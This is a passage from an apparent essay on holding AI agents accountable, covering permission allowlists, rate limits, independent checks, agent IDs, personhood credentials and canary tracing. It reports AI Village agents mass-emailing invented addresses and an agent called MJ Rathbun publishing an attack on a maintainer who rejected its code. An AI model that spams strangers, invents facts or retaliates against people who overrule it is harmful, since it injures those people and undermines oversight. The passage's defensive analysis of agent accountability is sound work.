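In other respects, agents are harder to control than weapons. A missile crew always has an object on a screen to identify, even if they get it wrong, but an agent can harm a person who appears in none of the data it uses. An agent can also repeat a mistake very quickly. In two weeks, the AI Village agents sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, and most of the emails contained errors. Most probably reached nobody because the agents had invented most of the addresses, but an agent better at finding addresses would have bothered more people.

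### Permission for the action instead of proof from the victim

A ban on unsolicited email protects Rob Pike and every other stranger without anyone having to enroll. The AI Village team put its ban in the agents' instructions, but it could also have used software to let them email only people who had agreed to hear from them. Like other permission allowlists, this one would fail safely, because someone left off by mistake would only miss an email they were willing to receive.

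The permission has to come from the right person. A user can allow an agent to spend the user's own money, but cannot consent on behalf of a passenger whose booking the agent cancels. An attacker can also trick an agent into using a valid permission for the wrong purpose, as happened to the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy".

Requiring consent from everyone an action affects would be impossible, and often wrong. A manufacturer that buys from one vendor deprives a competing vendor of revenue, but that competitor has no right to the sale. The workers who will use the supplies do have a right to safe ones, whether or not anyone asked for their consent. Someone has to decide which effects count as wrongs before any system can prevent them, and a list of people or permissions does not specify which effects those are.

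Limiting what an agent can do also protects people the system never detects, much as the 1991 weapons hold protected aircraft that Patriot crews had not identified. For example, a shared limit of five outgoing emails a day would have kept the AI Village agents to 70 emails in two weeks, whoever the recipients were. Like CaMeL, such limits reduce the amount of useful work the agent gets done.

A second check can help if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it catches 90 percent of harmful actions and its errors are independent of the first check's, 100 of the 1,000 unseen effects in the example remain. But if half of the unseen effects come from missing entries in a customer database that both checks use, the second check catches none of those 500 and misses 50 of the other 500, so 550 remain. Two language models that read the same incomplete record may not be much better than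 one. A spending limit or a delay adds more, because neither depends on the record.

### Finding out whose agent it was

An agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the open-source software Matplotlib, after Shambaugh rejected its code. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent was still active afterward and no one had claimed responsibility for it. Holding a credential would not have protected Shambaugh, because the agent targeted him by name, but a credential on the agent might have shown whom to hold responsible.

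*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more detailed version in which each instance, roughly one chat session, has its own ID. The ID could link to a description of the AI system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created. If an agent spammed an online forum, the forum could use the ID to notify the deployer, which could shut the agent down.

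This works only if the ID is genuine. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach someone else's ID to their own agent. Digital signatures and encrypted connections address much of this, but Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against innocent users. People could also lend their IDs, much as adults buy alcohol for minors. A company could use the records to rank users and unfairly deny some service.

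Strict ID requirements could shut people who run agents on their own computers out of some services, because they have no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They want services to remain open to agents without IDs, perhaps with lower limits on use. This is fairer to people who run their own agents, but it also lets malicious users leave the ID off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that services that deal only with agents could require IDs more easily than those that also serve people.

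Personhood credentials could show that a real person stands behind an agent without naming that person. A marketplace could suspend someone whose agent cheats others, and that person could not return with 50 new agents. But because the credential is anonymous, a victim could not use it to find out whom to sue.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a method that does not require every agent to register in advance. An investigator plants a distinctive marker, called a canary, in text that the agent will read, and the company that provides the AI model searches its records for the marker. The simplest canaries are strings of characters. Others carry the signal in the meaning of the text, so it survives if an adversary paraphrases it. The method can work even when the agent's owner is hiding, but only if the provider cooperates and the agent is still reading.

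Finding the owner may not settle who is to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a harmful order whose joint causes include a vendor's web page, the search that retrieved it, the model that followed it, and the authority that let the agent place orders. To divide the responsibility, someone needs a record that connects all these causes.

Most public descriptions of agents say little about how to respond after an agent acts. Of the 63 documents in Shi and DiFranzo's sample, 40 clearly showed how agents use tools, but only two did so for how to repair a mistake and only one for how to challenge an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behavior as less mature.

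An affected person may not need the agent's full log, which could expose other people's data. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that the person may need to know only what the agent did to them, on what authority, which organization is responsible and how to get the action corrected. The customer waiting at home for a sofa would need a message saying that the shop's agent had moved the delivery, with a number to call to move it back.
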